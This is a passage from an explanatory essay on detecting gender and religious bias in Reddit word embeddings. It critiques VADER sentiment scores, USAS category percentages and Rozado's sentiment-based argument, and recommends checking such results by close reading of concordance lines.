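VADER combines a list of rated words with a few rules of grammar. To build the list, Hutto and Gilbert collected over 9,000 candidates, including slang, acronyms and emoticons. Ten people, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, rated each candidate from -4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive) without seeing it in a sentence. Hutto and Gilbert dropped candidates that averaged zero or on which the raters disagreed widely (a standard deviation of 2.5 or more), which left about 7,500. *Okay* has a rating of 0.9, *good* 1.9, *great* 3.1 and *horrible* -2.5.

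To score a sentence, the program adds up the ratings of its words and adjusts them by the rules. "Extremely good", for example, counts for about 0.3 more than "good". VADER's *About the Scoring* explains that the program then converts the total to a number between -1 and 1. If the total is $s$, the formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 15}}$$

The average sentiment score for judgement of appearance in r/TheRedPill is slightly higher than that of the word *good* alone, which scores 0.44. *Great* alone scores 0.62.

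VADER does well at the task it was built for. Hutto and Gilbert tested it on 4,200 tweets and tweet-like texts, each rated by at least 20 people. Its scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.881, compared with 0.888 for a single human rater. It also sorted the tweets into positive, negative and neutral more accurately than individual raters did, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.96 against their 0.84. VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* lists further test sets of sentences from newspaper editorials, film reviews and product reviews.

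All of these tests used sentences or whole posts. NLTK, the software library that the Reddit researchers used, describes its copy of VADER as a tool for scoring sentences. A discovery tool gives VADER one word at a time, so its rules have no effect and the score depends only on the word's rating. The good results on tweets are therefore weak evidence of how well VADER scores a cluster. Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that a word's polarity depends on its context, but that the embeddings don't preserve this context, so the researchers can use only the word's general sentiment.

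A word's general sentiment score reflects how ten raters felt when they saw it on a screen. Hutto and Gilbert note that *catch* is negative in "there's a catch" but neutral when a fisherman sells one. Slang makes such differences between contexts larger. Someone outside r/TheRedPill would take *plate* to mean crockery and have no reason to find it positive or negative.

Averaging also hides disagreement. Suppose five of ten raters give a word 3 and the other five give it -1. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2, so the word stays on the list and counts as mildly positive, even though half the raters rated it negative. The file also records the individual ratings, but the program uses only the average.

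Most words in a community's vocabulary have no VADER rating. The r/TheRedPill embedding contains 59,712 words, and VADER's list would cover only about 13% of them even if every item on the list appeared in the embedding. Unrated words score zero, the same as neutral words. According to both Reddit papers, a word without a negative score can still be discriminatory in some contexts.

### Benevolent sexism

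In 1996 the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske distinguished hostile sexism, which is open antagonism towards women, from benevolent sexism, which feels affectionate to the person who holds it but confines women to a limited role. A man who believes that women are purer than men and need a man's protection may sincerely think he is praising them. A search for negative words would find hostile sexism but mostly miss beliefs like his.

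The best large-scale evidence that praise differs by gender comes from Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*. They used a corpus of 3.5 million digitised books in which a program had already marked the grammar of each sentence, and extracted about 37 million pairs of a noun and an adjective describing it. In word embeddings, an adjective can be associated with women without ever describing a woman. The extracted pairs avoid this problem because the grammar of a phrase like "the brave woman" shows that *brave* describes the woman.

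Nobody had labelled these pairs as positive or negative, so the researchers' model treats sentiment as a hidden variable. For an adjective $a$, a noun $n$ and a sentiment $s$, it splits the probability into three factors:

$$P(a, n, s) = P(n) \times P(s \mid n) \times P(a \mid n, s)$$

From left to right, these are how common the noun is, how often descriptions of it are positive, negative or neutral, and how likely a particular adjective is once the noun and the sentiment are fixed. A sentiment word list guides the model's estimates. An adjective ranks high for, say, women and positive sentiment if it is much more common there than in the corpus as a whole. Some of the high-ranking adjectives are:

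| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Women | *beautiful, chaste, fertile, vivacious* | *barren, nagging, unmarried, shrewish* |
| Men | *brave, rational, reliable, honorable* | *brutal, unjust, idle, bigoted* |

Hoyle and colleagues took the 200 highest-ranking adjectives for each gender and sentiment and sorted them into 13 types of meaning, such as body, behaviour and feeling. Adjectives for women concerned the body significantly more often than those for men. In a separate analysis of overall sentiment, 31% of the top adjectives for women were negative, against 30% for men. The only significant difference in sentiment was that men's adjectives were more often neutral.

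A researcher with only the sentiment figures would have reported that books treat women and men about equally. *Chaste* and *fertile* count as compliments in this corpus, but they praise a woman for her sexual restraint and her ability to have children. The verbs show a similar pattern, though with fewer significant differences. Among the positive verbs most typical of men as subjects are *protect*, *rescue* and *win*, while women more typically *smile*, *giggle* and *marry*. (They also *champion*, so the division isn't complete.)

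Hoyle and colleagues compared their results with 63 adjectives that psychologists classified in 1975 as stereotypically male or female, and found a correlation of 0.59. This makes it more likely that the lists reflect stereotypes and not just quirks of the corpus. But they pooled books from different periods and ignored genre and the author's gender, so *chaste* may be in the lists more because of old novels and sermons than because of current writing.

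### Rozado's case for measuring sentiment

Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, relies on sentiment and reaches a very different conclusion about who is at a disadvantage. He searched for papers on bias in word embeddings and found 28, of which 26 mentioned gender. Nineteen of those described bias against women, and none considered possible bias against men. He suspected that researchers had found the biases they were looking for.

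His own test uses much longer word lists. He subtracts the combined vector of words for men from the combined vector of words for women, which gives an axis with a male and a female end. He then takes 3,623 words that a long-established list labels positive or negative, places them on the axis, and calculates whether the positive words tend to lie towards one end. He ran this test on seven widely used embeddings and many kinds of groups, and repeated it with 16 other sentiment lists.

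In most of the seven embeddings, positive words lay closer to the female end and negative words closer to the male end. When Rozado used first names instead of words such as *woman* and *man*, the result was near neutral in five of them. The embeddings also associated negative words with conservatives, Muslims, old people, working-class and middle-class people, plain looks and first names popular among African Americans. Rozado concludes that concerns about bias against women in embeddings are "perhaps overstated".

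The point about selective evidence is fair. Researchers often note that *programmer* and *engineer* lean towards men, but so do *janitor*, *beggar* and *murderer*. The results also hold up well across the 17 word lists, which had an average correlation of 0.84, and removing a quarter of the words that defined an axis hardly changed them. The 50 pleasant and unpleasant words of the WEAT showed no gender lean, while most of the longer lists did, which is a good reason not to rely on so few words.

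This finding about sentiment is solid, and it fits the cheerful clusters for women on Reddit and in Google News. But it supports a conclusion about who is disfavoured only if positive words are a sign of favour. *Gorgeous* and *competent* both count as positive, and we can't tell from a total whether a group gets its positive words for looks or for ability. Rozado also found that good looks go with positive words in every embedding. If words for beauty lean towards women, as in Google News, they could account for part of the positive association with women.

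Rozado sees the same problem with negative words. He points out that sentiment lists usually label both *sufferer* and *uncompassionate* as negative, although *sufferer* invites sympathy and *uncompassionate* describes a character flaw. An article that sides entirely with people cheated by a landlord would still be full of negative words.

He therefore checked what kind of negative words the embeddings associate with conservatives. He took 3,872 pairs of opposites, such as *unintelligent* and *intelligent*, and looked for those that best matched the axis from conservatives to liberals. The words at the conservative end were *narrow-minded*, *intolerant*, *uneducated* and *stingy*, which are insults rather than descriptions of misfortune. These words are better evidence of a hostile portrayal than the overall correlation. His conclusion about women needs a similar check of the positive words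 associated with them. The results from Google News and from Hoyle and colleagues suggest that many of those words would concern appearance.

The negative associations with men still matter. Hoyle and colleagues also found that negative verbs with men as subjects often concern violence, such as *murder* and *threaten*. On r/dating_advice, the words that lean towards men include *pathetic* and *unreliable*. Sentiment scores are fairly good at detecting open hostility towards any group but much worse at detecting condescension, so a comparison based on sentiment alone will understate the bias against any group that people demean politely.

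### Would a model that reads whole sentences help?

The problem may come from scoring words one at a time, and a model that processes the whole comment might identify what *casual* refers to. Ferrer and colleagues suggest that future work could use models such as BERT, a Google language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence.

A good sentiment model that reads whole sentences can recognise negation and often sarcasm, and can tell a fisherman's catch from a catch in a contract, but it would be no better at detecting demeaning framing. VADER already gets the sentiment right in the four sentences at the start of this section. A man who says that a woman would look great on his arm is speaking positively, so a better model should give the same answer and still miss that he treats her as an accessory.

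The same goes for an invented comment in the style of the forum: "Kept it casual with three girls this month and never felt better." The writer is pleased with his own success, so "positive" is the correct label, but it doesn't show how he views the women. It would be more useful to measure regard, which is how favourably a text presents a group. That might well separate this comment from the one about the surgeon.

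A model that scores regard, or how favourably a text presents a group, would have trouble with benevolent sexism. "Women are pure and deserve our protection" presents women favourably, so a high score would be correct. Any scale from unfavourable to favourable has this limitation, however accurate the model is, because a compliment can restrict people as much as an insult can.

Researchers could instead ask a language model about framing directly, for example whether a comment treats women as people with aims of their own. Current models could probably answer that well in clear cases. Researchers would still have to decide which roles count as demeaning and compare the model's answers with their own reading of a sample of comments, including any slang. Ferrer and colleagues warn that some sentiment tools give biased results. A language model might likewise judge the same sentence differently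 depending on which group it mentions, so researchers would need to test for that before using the model to look for bias.

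## What the relative frequency of a category shows

Ferrer-Aran and colleagues support their reading of *casual* with the topics of the other clusters. If many of the words that lean towards women in r/TheRedPill concern sex and looks, a cheerful word like *casual* is probably used in the same kind of talk. Their evidence is a percentage for each semantic category.

### From labels to percentages

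Once the program has given the clusters their USAS labels, it calculates how common each category $d$ is for each group:

$$r_d = \frac{\text{the group's clusters labelled } d}{\text{all of the group's labelled clusters}}$$

If 20 of the women's clusters have a label and 5 of those are labelled "Clothes", the relative frequency of "Clothes" is 25%. The program calculates these frequencies separately for each group, so each group's percentages add up to 100.

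These are the main results for r/TheRedPill:

| Women | Share | Men | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual relationships | 26.3% | Personal names | 33% |
| Appearance (including clothes) | 12.3% | Power | 15.8% |
| Objects | 7% | Violence and crime | 14% |
| | | Warfare | 10.5% |

Ferrer-Aran and colleagues conclude that the forum's language objectifies women and presents men as strong, successful agents.

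### What the percentages add to the reading of *casual*

*Casual* could describe clothes, a chat or a part-time job, but it more likely describes sex in a corpus where sexual relationships are the largest category for women. The largest categories concern sex and looks, so the positive words are also less likely to be praise for women's work or ideas.

However, a category shows the topic of a cluster, not the role the writers give women. A forum where women discuss their own casual relationships could have just as large a share in the sex category. The percentages therefore make it very likely that *casual* has a sexual meaning, but they are weaker evidence that the writers treat women as conquests.

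The "Objects" category is weaker evidence of objectification than it seems, because USAS uses it for things such as coffee pots, and a word in it doesn't have to treat anybody as an object. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues don't list the clusters in it, but one of them may well be *plate*, which in ordinary English is crockery. Calling a sexual partner a plate is certainly objectifying, but if the program put the word under "Objects", it did so because its dictionary lacks the slang meaning.

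The men's categories can also be read in other ways. Warfare, violence and crime together make up 24.5% of the men's clusters, a larger share than power. This result could fit a forum that admires strong men, one that considers men dangerous, or one that sees them as victims.

In *The representation of gendered social actors across five manosphere communities on Reddit*, Krendel, McGlashan and Koller (2022) read 10,800 lines containing *women*, *girls*, *men* or *guys* from r/TheRedPill and four other forums in the "manosphere", a network of anti-feminist websites. They found both sexes portrayed as perpetrators and as victims of violence. When *hit* appeared near *girls*, for example, the commenter was often insisting that girls hit men too.

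Krendel (2020), in *The men and women, guys and girls of the 'manosphere'*, read 427 such lines, all from the Red Pill forum. She found that the writers often cast men as victims of women and of institutions such as the law, and did not present men as more powerful than women. The discovery tool found clusters such as *leader* and *genius* on the men's side. These findings are compatible because people can use the vocabulary of power to complain that they have none, or to advise each other on how to get some.

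### Islam and Christianity in r/atheism

The contrast between the two religions in r/atheism is even sharper:

| Islam | Share | Christianity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people, places and other things | 39% | Religion | almost half |
| Warfare | 20.8% | Personal names | 13.1% |
| Calm, violent or angry | 14.3% | Speech acts | 9.3% |
| Crime | 10.4% | General ethics | 6.5% |

Three categories connected with violence and crime account for 45.5% of the Islam clusters. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues report none of them for Christianity. They take this to suggest that the forum evaluates the two religions differently.

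They also offer the less damning explanation that members discuss Islam through public figures and news events, and Christianity through its doctrines. Both explanations could be true, since people who write about a religion mainly after an atrocity may come to see its followers as violent. But a comment that blames Muslims for terrorism and one that objects to blaming them would both connect *terrorism* with Islam.

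The group words probably add to the contrast. The list for Islam includes *emir*, *sultan* and *ayatollah*, which refer to rulers and clerics, while the list for Christianity includes *resurrection*, *salvation* and *trinity*, which refer to doctrines.

The choice of words to analyse matters too. In the 2020 version, which used only adjectives for this forum, warfare was just the tenth most common category for Islam. Ferrer and colleagues called that analysis "more suggestive than conclusive".

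### What the percentages count

The measure counts clusters, so it doesn't show how often people say something. In r/atheism, the words in the cluster named *evolution* occur more than 259,000 times, but the cluster counts the same as one with a single, much rarer word. Frequency does affect which words get into the clusters. Ferrer and Van Nuenen (2020) write on the tool's website, *Discovering And Interpreting Conceptual Biases*, that in r/TheRedPill the words leaning towards men are more frequent, while those leaning towards women lean more strongly. Neither difference affects the category percentages. The website's description of the category charts as a way to get "a general idea" of the biases is about right.

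The percentages also depend on how finely the program divides the words. Ten words about sex could form one large cluster or five small ones, which would count five times as much. Ferrer and colleagues tested this for the 2020 version by varying the number of clusters. Most of the top ten categories kept similar shares, but a few did not, such as kinship for women and education for men. On average, seven of the ten most common categories were the same across settings.

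A bigger problem is how few clusters there are. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues found 93 clusters for women and 102 for men in r/TheRedPill, but the published percentages can't be shares of those totals. With 93 clusters, 24 of them would be 25.8% and 25 would be 26.9%, so no whole number gives 26.3%. The paper doesn't state how many clusters the percentages are based on, but 57 for each gender fits all of them:

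| Women's category | Clusters out of 57 | Men's category | Clusters out of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual relationships | 15 | Personal names | 19 |
| Appearance | 7 | Power | 9 |
| Objects | 4 | Violence and crime | 8 |
| | | Warfare | 6 |

This is an inference from the published figures. The men's percentages would also fit a total of 95 clusters if the researchers rounded 14% and 33% to whole numbers. For r/atheism, the figures fit 107 clusters for Christianity and either 77 or 154 for Islam.

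If the total is 57, each cluster accounts for nearly two percentage points, so relabelling one objects cluster, such as *plate*, would cut that category from 7% to 5.3%. A few such changes would not close the gap between the 15 clusters about sexual relationships and the 4 about objects, but they could change the order of the men's categories, because power, violence and warfare are only a few clusters apart.

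The percentages also depend on which clusters are missing from the total. Some probably had no USAS label. The charts also omit categories with less than 2% of the clusters, so the 57 may include only clusters in the categories shown. In that case, the percentages overstate the share of every category shown. For example, 15 clusters are 26.3% of 57 but 16% of all 93.

Leaving out a category, even one that is hard to interpret, can raise the shares of the others without any change in what people wrote in either forum. If we leave out personal names, which aren't a topic, the share of power among the men's clusters rises from 15.8% to about 24%. If we leave out all names for Islam, the combined share of the three categories connected with violence and crime rises from 45.5% to about 75%.

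Ferrer-Aran and colleagues checked whether the categories were stable. For each forum, they trained four more models, each on a random half of the comments, and compared the lists of categories that covered more than 1% of the clusters. They used the overlap coefficient, which is the number of categories that two lists share divided by the length of the shorter list. For r/TheRedPill, the new lists had an average overlap of 0.83 with the original list, for both women and men.

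This is good evidence that the same topics keep coming up. But a category counts as shared whether it covers 2% of the clusters or 26%, so the test can't show how much the percentages would vary.

### When the label is wrong or misleading

Some clusters end up in the wrong category. In *Creating a Hybrid Rule and Neural Network Based Semantic Tagger*, Moore, Rayson and colleagues (2026) tested a recent version of the USAS tagger on English text from a coffee website. Its first choice of category was correct for 72.4% of the words. At that rate, about 16 of 57 one-word clusters would have the wrong label.

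The true figure for Reddit could be lower, because Moore and colleagues consider an older version of the tagger more accurate. It could also be higher, because they tested words about coffee in sentences, while the discovery tool looks up words from a list that includes slang. A typical cluster has so few words that correct labels will rarely offset a wrong one.

The 2020 version could also introduce errors by copying the nearest cluster's label whenever USAS recognised none of the words in a cluster. This is how *interracial* ended up under sexual relationships.

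The label makes some sense, since people on a dating forum probably use *interracial* mostly for couples, but it hides that the word is about race. A researcher looking through the categories for signs of racial bias would have no reason to open this one. USAS often can't label slang either, such as the forum's *fugly* ("very ugly"). A cluster of unknown slang is more likely to be next to a cluster from a large category, so copying labels can make large categories even larger.

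In r/atheism, the 2020 version put *unbaptized* and *eternal* in a category for time. Ferrer and colleagues don't explain why, but a copied label would account for it.

A correct label can still mislead, because the same category can cover very different subjects. "Anatomy and physiology" was the most common category for women in r/TheRedPill in 2020. The adjectives that leaned most towards women there included *anal*, and the category probably reflects the forum's interest in women's bodies and sex. The same category was the fourth most common for Christianity in r/atheism, where it contained *biological*, *evolutionary* and *genetic*. Those words presumably come from arguments about creationism, though the label alone might suggest an interest in Christians' bodies.

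"Judgement of appearance" is similarly broad. In 2020 it was among the ten most common categories for Islam in r/atheism, together with ethics and warfare. The examples that Ferrer and colleagues give for these three categories are *oppressive*, *offensive* and *totalitarian*, none of which is about how Muslims look.

### What to compare the percentages with

A share of 26.3% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. The tool compares each group with one other group, which is useful because sexual relationships are a common topic among the women's clusters but not the men's. But it clusters each group's words separately, so it can't show where a single topic includes words associated with both groups.

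*Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language* (2019) describes a method that clusters words associated with women together with words associated with men, then reports the ratio of the two in each cluster. In texts about celebrities, a cluster labelled "lover" contained *boyfriend* and *hubby*, which were associated with women, and *wife* and *girlfriend*, which were associated with men. Separate lists of categories for women and men might have shown only that relationships were common for both.

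Comparing men with women inside r/TheRedPill also can't show whether the forum is unusual. Ferrer and colleagues therefore ran the 2020 version on r/dating_advice, a forum with a similar subject but different rules, where moderators remove sexist remarks. Together with their results for Google News, this gives three sets of ranks, where 1 is the most common category:

| Category | r/TheRedPill (women / men) | r/dating_advice (women / men) | Google News (women / men) |
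|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual relationships | 2 / 30 | Outside both top tens | Outside both top tens |
| Anatomy and physiology | 1 / 25 | Outside both top tens | 5 / 11 |
| Judgement of appearance | 3 / 40 | 6 / 2 | 9 / 29 |
| Power | 61 / 1 | 51 / 3 | 8 / 4 |

Power ranks higher for men in all three corpora, so this part of the r/TheRedPill pattern isn't peculiar to that forum. Judgement of appearance, however, ranks higher for women in r/TheRedPill and for men in r/dating_advice. Its average sentiment is positive for women in r/TheRedPill (0.475) and negative for men in r/dating_advice (-0.148).

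Ferrer and colleagues conclude that r/dating_advice seems slightly biased against men, and its other clusters for men, such as *irresponsible*, *erratic* and *unreliable*, support this. It would be less safe to conclude that people there insult men's looks, because the words leaning towards men include *gross*, which may well describe how a man behaved on a date, and the category can fit words loosely, as it does with *offensive* in r/atheism.

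The ranks are imprecise. Ferrer and colleagues sorted the adjectives from r/dating_advice into only 30 clusters for each gender, so the second-ranked label may apply to only a few clusters. In r/TheRedPill, each gender had 45 clusters, but the men's clusters had 62 different labels because a cluster could have more than one. Many of those labels probably belonged to just one or two clusters, which makes the difference between 30th and 40th place, for example, almost meaningless.

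Comparing the forum with general English helps to separate its members' views from habits that most writers share. Krendel cites Pearce's 2008 study of the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words. The study found that texts more often presented men as powerful, strong and responsible for violence, and women as attractive and as romantic or sexual partners. The discovery tool found roughly the same categories in r/TheRedPill. Krendel and colleagues likewise describe the manosphere's portrayal of women as an extension of the mainstream one.

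A small part of the contrast may come from how abstract the words are. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that abstract words lean slightly towards men in 11 of 12 language models. Power is more abstract than clothes, so it might lean towards men in almost any corpus. But the average correlation for single words was only about 0.09, far too weak to explain the difference between first place and 61st.

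The best comparison would run the same version of the tool, with the same settings and parts of speech, on r/TheRedPill, several similar forums and a large general corpus. In *Keywords of the manosphere*, McGlashan and Krendel (2023) do something similar with individual words, comparing five forums to find the words distinctive of only one.

From the results so far, the large share for sexual relationships looks like the most distinctive part of the r/TheRedPill pattern. In the 2020 version, that category isn't among the ten most common for women in either of the other corpora. (Relationships are common for women in the revised Google News results, but Ferrer-Aran and colleagues give no percentage.) This difference supports their reading of *casual*, which depends more on the sexual relationships category than on any other.

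## How to read a biased concept in context

In r/TheRedPill, *casual* very likely refers to sex, but the percentages for semantic categories can't show how the commenters talk about the women involved. Somebody has to read the comments to find that out. Linguists often do this with a concordance, which is a list of every occurrence of a word with the text around it. Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that, without a human in the loop, we can't learn much from their tool about what biases "mean in context". They point to critical discourse analysis for that, a way of studying texts with a particular focus on power and ideology.

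### Five kinds of context

The rest of the sentence shows how a word is connected to the group. In *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) consider a hypothetical result in which the text around *women* is close to *unpleasant*. The people who wrote the text might think women are unpleasant, or they might be discussing unpleasant things that happen to women. In the same study, health occupations were close to *unhealthy*, presumably because doctors deal with illness. Readers are unlikely to conclude from this that doctors are unwell, but they could easily make the equivalent mistake about women.

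A sentence can also contain a claim that its writer rejects. Reddit users often quote the comment they are answering, and a quoted passage starts with a ">" sign. In *Using Platform Signals for Distinguishing Discourses*, a study of two men's forums, LaViolette and Hogan (2019) left out comments that began with this sign. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues removed special characters, presumably including this sign, before training their embeddings. If so, an insult that a user quoted in order to object to it counted the same as one the user meant.

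Jargon can make a cluster unreadable or misleading. One of the women's clusters in r/TheRedPill is *ons*, which looks like a typing error but stands for "one-night stand", because the researchers converted all the text to lower case. The most frequent negative cluster for men on the forum contains *cuck*. Men on such forums use the word for other men whom they consider weak, and Ferrer-Aran and colleagues read it as a sign of men competing with each other for power. A reader who didn't know this usage might suspect hostility to men in general.

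Some words lean towards a group because of a particular person or event. In *A useful methodological synergy?*, Baker, Gabrielatos and colleagues (2008) studied 140 million words of British newspaper articles from 1996 to 2005 about refugees, asylum seekers, immigrants and migrants. For each year, they listed the words that appeared unusually often near these terms. On average, 92% of the words were on the list in no more than five of the ten years. Coverage also rose sharply around events such as the Kosovo war and the September 11 attacks. An embedding trained on all ten years would not separate words tied to one event from words that journalists used throughout, so it helps to check the dates of concordance lines.

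Finally, people in communities with different purposes can use the same words to make different points. LaViolette and Hogan compared r/MensRights, which is anti-feminist, with r/MensLib, which is pro-feminist. Both forums discuss suicide among men, child custody and boys' results at school. In a discussion of suicide on r/MensLib, one commenter wrote that "now men are kind of out of place". On r/MensRights this could easily be a complaint about feminism. The r/MensLib commenter meant that women's roles have changed a lot while men's have changed more slowly, and LaViolette and Hogan take this to imply that men's roles should change too.

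### *Omar*, *ali* and *trump*

Names are especially easy to misread because a reader who recognises one may stop looking for other explanations. In r/atheism, the cluster *omar*, which leans strongly towards Islam, also contains *sheikh* and *ahmed*. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues write that these words "likely refer to" Ahmed Omar Saeed Sheikh, whom they describe as a British militant convicted of kidnapping Western tourists in India in 1994. They take the names as a sign that the forum's discussion of Islam is concerned with hostility and violence, but they cite no comments.

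This is little more than a guess. *Omar* and *ahmed* are common names, and words can share a cluster without ever appearing together. Commenters could have been writing about Mullah Omar, who founded the Taliban, or about the poet Omar Khayyam. *Sheikh* is also a title, and the group words for Islam include another spelling of it, *sheik*, so *sheikh* would lean towards Islam even if no one on the forum had heard of the militant.

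This interpretation would be easy to check by searching the comments for the three words and counting how often they occur together as one man's name. If only a few occurrences of *omar* refer to him, the interpretation is wrong.

The cluster of *ali*, *hirsi* and *ayaan* is a better case. The last two are rare names in English, so many of the comments must be about Ayaan Hirsi Ali, though some uses of *ali* could refer to the boxer. But the commenters could have had different opinions of her. Members of an atheist forum may well have been recommending her criticism of forced marriage and honour violence, while others may have been reporting threats against her or accusing her of prejudice. In each case her name would appear in discussions of Islam, so the embedding would associate it with Islam.

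Ferrer-Aran and colleagues treat Hirsi Ali's name, like *omar*, as a sign of concern with hostility and violence. They may be right, but the two names would be evidence of different things. Comments about a militant would connect Islam with someone who commits violence. Commenters who mention Hirsi Ali might be expressing sympathy for Muslim women who suffer violence, or they might be citing her as an authority for hostile claims about Muslims in general. A reader would have to sort the comments to find out which use is more common.

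In r/TheRedPill, *trump* and *obama* share a cluster that leans towards men, and the researchers interpret them as role models of strength and power. A simpler explanation is that both are men, so people refer to them as *he* and *him*, which are among the group words for men. The names would lean the same way on a forum whose members despised them. They would also be common, because each man was president for part of the period that the comments cover. Converting everything to lower case also merges the name *Trump* with the verb, as in "looks trump personality".

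The names of female politicians would be a useful comparison. If *merkel* leans towards women about as strongly as *obama* leans towards men, pronouns could explain both associations. To show that the two presidents are role models, the researchers would need comments that hold them up as examples to follow.

### *Abusive* and *narcissistic* in r/dating_advice

In r/dating_advice, the most negative clusters for men include *abusive*; *miserable* and *depressed*; and *narcissistic*, *misogynistic*, *egotistical* and *arrogant*. The word most strongly biased towards men is *molest*, which the software mislabelled as an adjective. Ferrer and colleagues conclude that the forum has a significant negative bias against men.

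The commenters may be expressing contempt for men, but people also often go to an advice forum because something has gone wrong. Someone who asks whether to leave an abusive boyfriend is describing how one man behaves, and a few thousand such questions would associate *abusive* with men even if nobody on the forum had a low opinion of men in general. *Misogynistic* criticises sexism. *Miserable* and *depressed* describe suffering, and men may have used these words about themselves after a break-up. To interpret *molest*, we would need to know who did it to whom, or whether the commenter was denying that it happened.

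The forum's moderators remove sexist remarks, which makes sweeping attacks on men less likely. *Abusive* is therefore more likely to come from reports of mistreatment than from contempt. Such reports are a weaker explanation for *pathetic*, *stupid* and *foolish*, which appear together in another of the men's clusters and sound more like insults, though some men may be insulting themselves.

### What researchers have learned from close reading

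Baker and colleagues wanted to find out how critical discourse analysis and computer searches of large corpora could support each other. One of their examples is the phrase *pose as*. When writing about refugees and other migrants, tabloids used it eight times as often as broadsheets, the more serious newspapers. The researchers then read each use in its context and recorded who was posing as whom, why, and whether the article accepted or challenged the claim. These are most of the uses they found:

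| What the article describes | Stance towards migrants | Tabloids | Broadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals, terrorists or others pose as refugees to enter the country (reported as fact) | Negative | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Someone else makes this claim and the article challenges it | Neutral or positive | None | 11.5% |
| Migrants pose as students, nurses or tourists | Negative | 23.4% | None |
| Police or reporters pose as migrants to expose a lax system | Negative | 22.9% | 16.7% |
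| Reporters pose as migrants to investigate a harsh system | Positive | None | 11.5% |
| Soldiers or criminals pose as aid workers to harm migrants | Positive | 1.9% | None |

Reading the articles showed a negative stance in 98.1% of the tabloid uses and 75.6% of the broadsheet uses. Broadsheets used the phrase much less often, but those uses were still mostly negative. The phrase isn't a reliable sign of hostility, though, because almost a quarter of the broadsheet uses were neutral or sympathetic. Knowing who is posing doesn't reveal the stance either, since a reporter can pose as an asylum seeker for a hostile article or a sympathetic one.

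Whole articles can reveal more than single sentences. In April 2005 *The Guardian*, a liberal broadsheet, defended the Labour government against the Conservative leader Michael Howard, who had accused it of failing to control asylum. The newspaper replied that the government's "coercive controls" had cut applications by two-thirds. Baker and colleagues point out that the article refers to asylum seekers only as numbers of applications and cases, and treats the reduction as a success. Someone who recorded only that the article opposed Howard could easily have counted it as favourable to asylum seekers.

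LaViolette and Hogan used close reading to explain some surprising word counts. In 677,866 comments from 2016 and 2017, *masculinity* was about eight times as frequent in r/MensLib as in r/MensRights, although both forums are about men. *She* and *her* were more frequent in r/MensRights. One r/MensLib comment helps to explain the first result, insisting that masculinity means male gender roles and not men themselves. If a discovery tool found that *toxic* was associated with men in this forum, the result would look like an insult to men, but many commenters might be criticising the pressures on them.

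The researchers connect *she* and *her* with grievances against individual women. This is plausible, but one of the comments they quote shows why pronouns need checking. A man says he had his wife write a paper for a class they were both taking. She got an A for her own paper, while the one with his name on it got a C. *She* refers to his wife, who helped him, but he is angry with the professor.

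LaViolette and Hogan also don't count how many comments fit each interpretation. After finishing the analysis, they chose two comments to open their paper because these illustrated the contrast well. Such examples make an interpretation easier to understand, but they are weak evidence that it fits most of the forum. Baker and colleagues discuss the same problem in critical discourse analysis, where researchers may pick a text because it caught their attention, and such texts are often unusual.

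### How to read a concordance

Baker and colleagues recommend alternating between counting and reading. Researchers first learn about the background, then look for patterns in the whole corpus, read a representative sample closely, and test any new ideas on the corpus again. For a biased concept, this could work as follows:

1. Write down the first interpretation and what would count against it. For *abusive* in r/dating_advice, the interpretation might be "commenters have a low opinion of men". Many comments about particular boyfriends would count against it.
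2. Draw a random sample from all the occurrences of the word, with no more than one line per commenter. Include lines that don't mention the group, because the word's vector depends on them too.
3. For each line, record who says what about whom. Note whether the writer asserts the claim, quotes it, asks about it or rejects it, and whether it concerns one person or the whole group.
4. Look for counterexamples in the rest of the corpus.
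5. Do the same for the other group.
6. Revise the label, then test the new one on a fresh sample.

Here are eight invented lines for *abusive*:

| Invented line | Who is supposed to be abusive | What the writer is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. My ex was abusive and it took me two years to leave him. | One man | Reporting mistreatment |
| 2. Men are all abusive once they get comfortable. | Men in general | Asserting a generalisation |
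| 3. Stop telling her that all men are abusive. | Men in general | Rejecting a generalisation |
| 4. Is it abusive if he reads my texts? | Possibly one man | Asking for advice |
| 5. She got abusive when I said it was over. | One woman | Reporting mistreatment |
| 6. My abusive dad is why I freeze when people shout. | One man | Explaining a reaction |
| 7. He says I'm abusive because I forgot his birthday. | The writer | Reporting an accusation |
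| 8. I was abusive to my last girlfriend and I'm getting help. | The writer | Admitting a fault |

Only line 2 expresses a low opinion of men in general. Line 3 uses almost the same words to object to that opinion. In line 7, the man is the one making the accusation, but *he* and *his* are both within four words of *abusive*, so the line would still help pull *abusive* towards men in an embedding with a four-word window. Line 8 doesn't state the writer's gender, so a careful reader would mark it as unknown rather than assume the writer is a man.

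If a real sample looked like this, "contempt for men" would be the wrong label. "Mistreatment in relationships, mostly by men" would be better, though eight lines are far too few to be sure.

Bias strength is a difference between two groups, so interpreting it requires comparing how the concept is used for each. "Abusive" could lean towards men because commenters describe abusive women in the same way as abusive men, but less often. The lean would then reflect how many reports there are of each. The same score could also arise if commenters wrote "men are abusive" but "my ex-girlfriend was abusive", which would suggest that they generalise about men and not about women.

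A sample can easily miss rare uses. If 1% of the occurrences are of a certain kind, the chance that 100 random lines include none of them is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 300 lines it falls to about 5%. Similarly, in a study by Baker and colleagues, the researcher who read a small selection of articles concluded that positive portrayals of migrants were almost non-existent. A colleague who searched the whole corpus found a small number in the broadsheets, including an article that praised the "talent and vibrancy" of immigrants.

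On Reddit, it also helps to draw a separate sample of comments with many upvotes, because a random sample doesn't show which comments members reward. LaViolette and Hogan trained programs to tell which of the two men's forums a comment came from, and accuracy rose by two to three percentage points when highly rated comments were more likely to be in the sample. A hostile comment about men with hundreds of upvotes would be stronger evidence of the forum's attitudes than the same comment with none.

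### Using models that take the sentence into account

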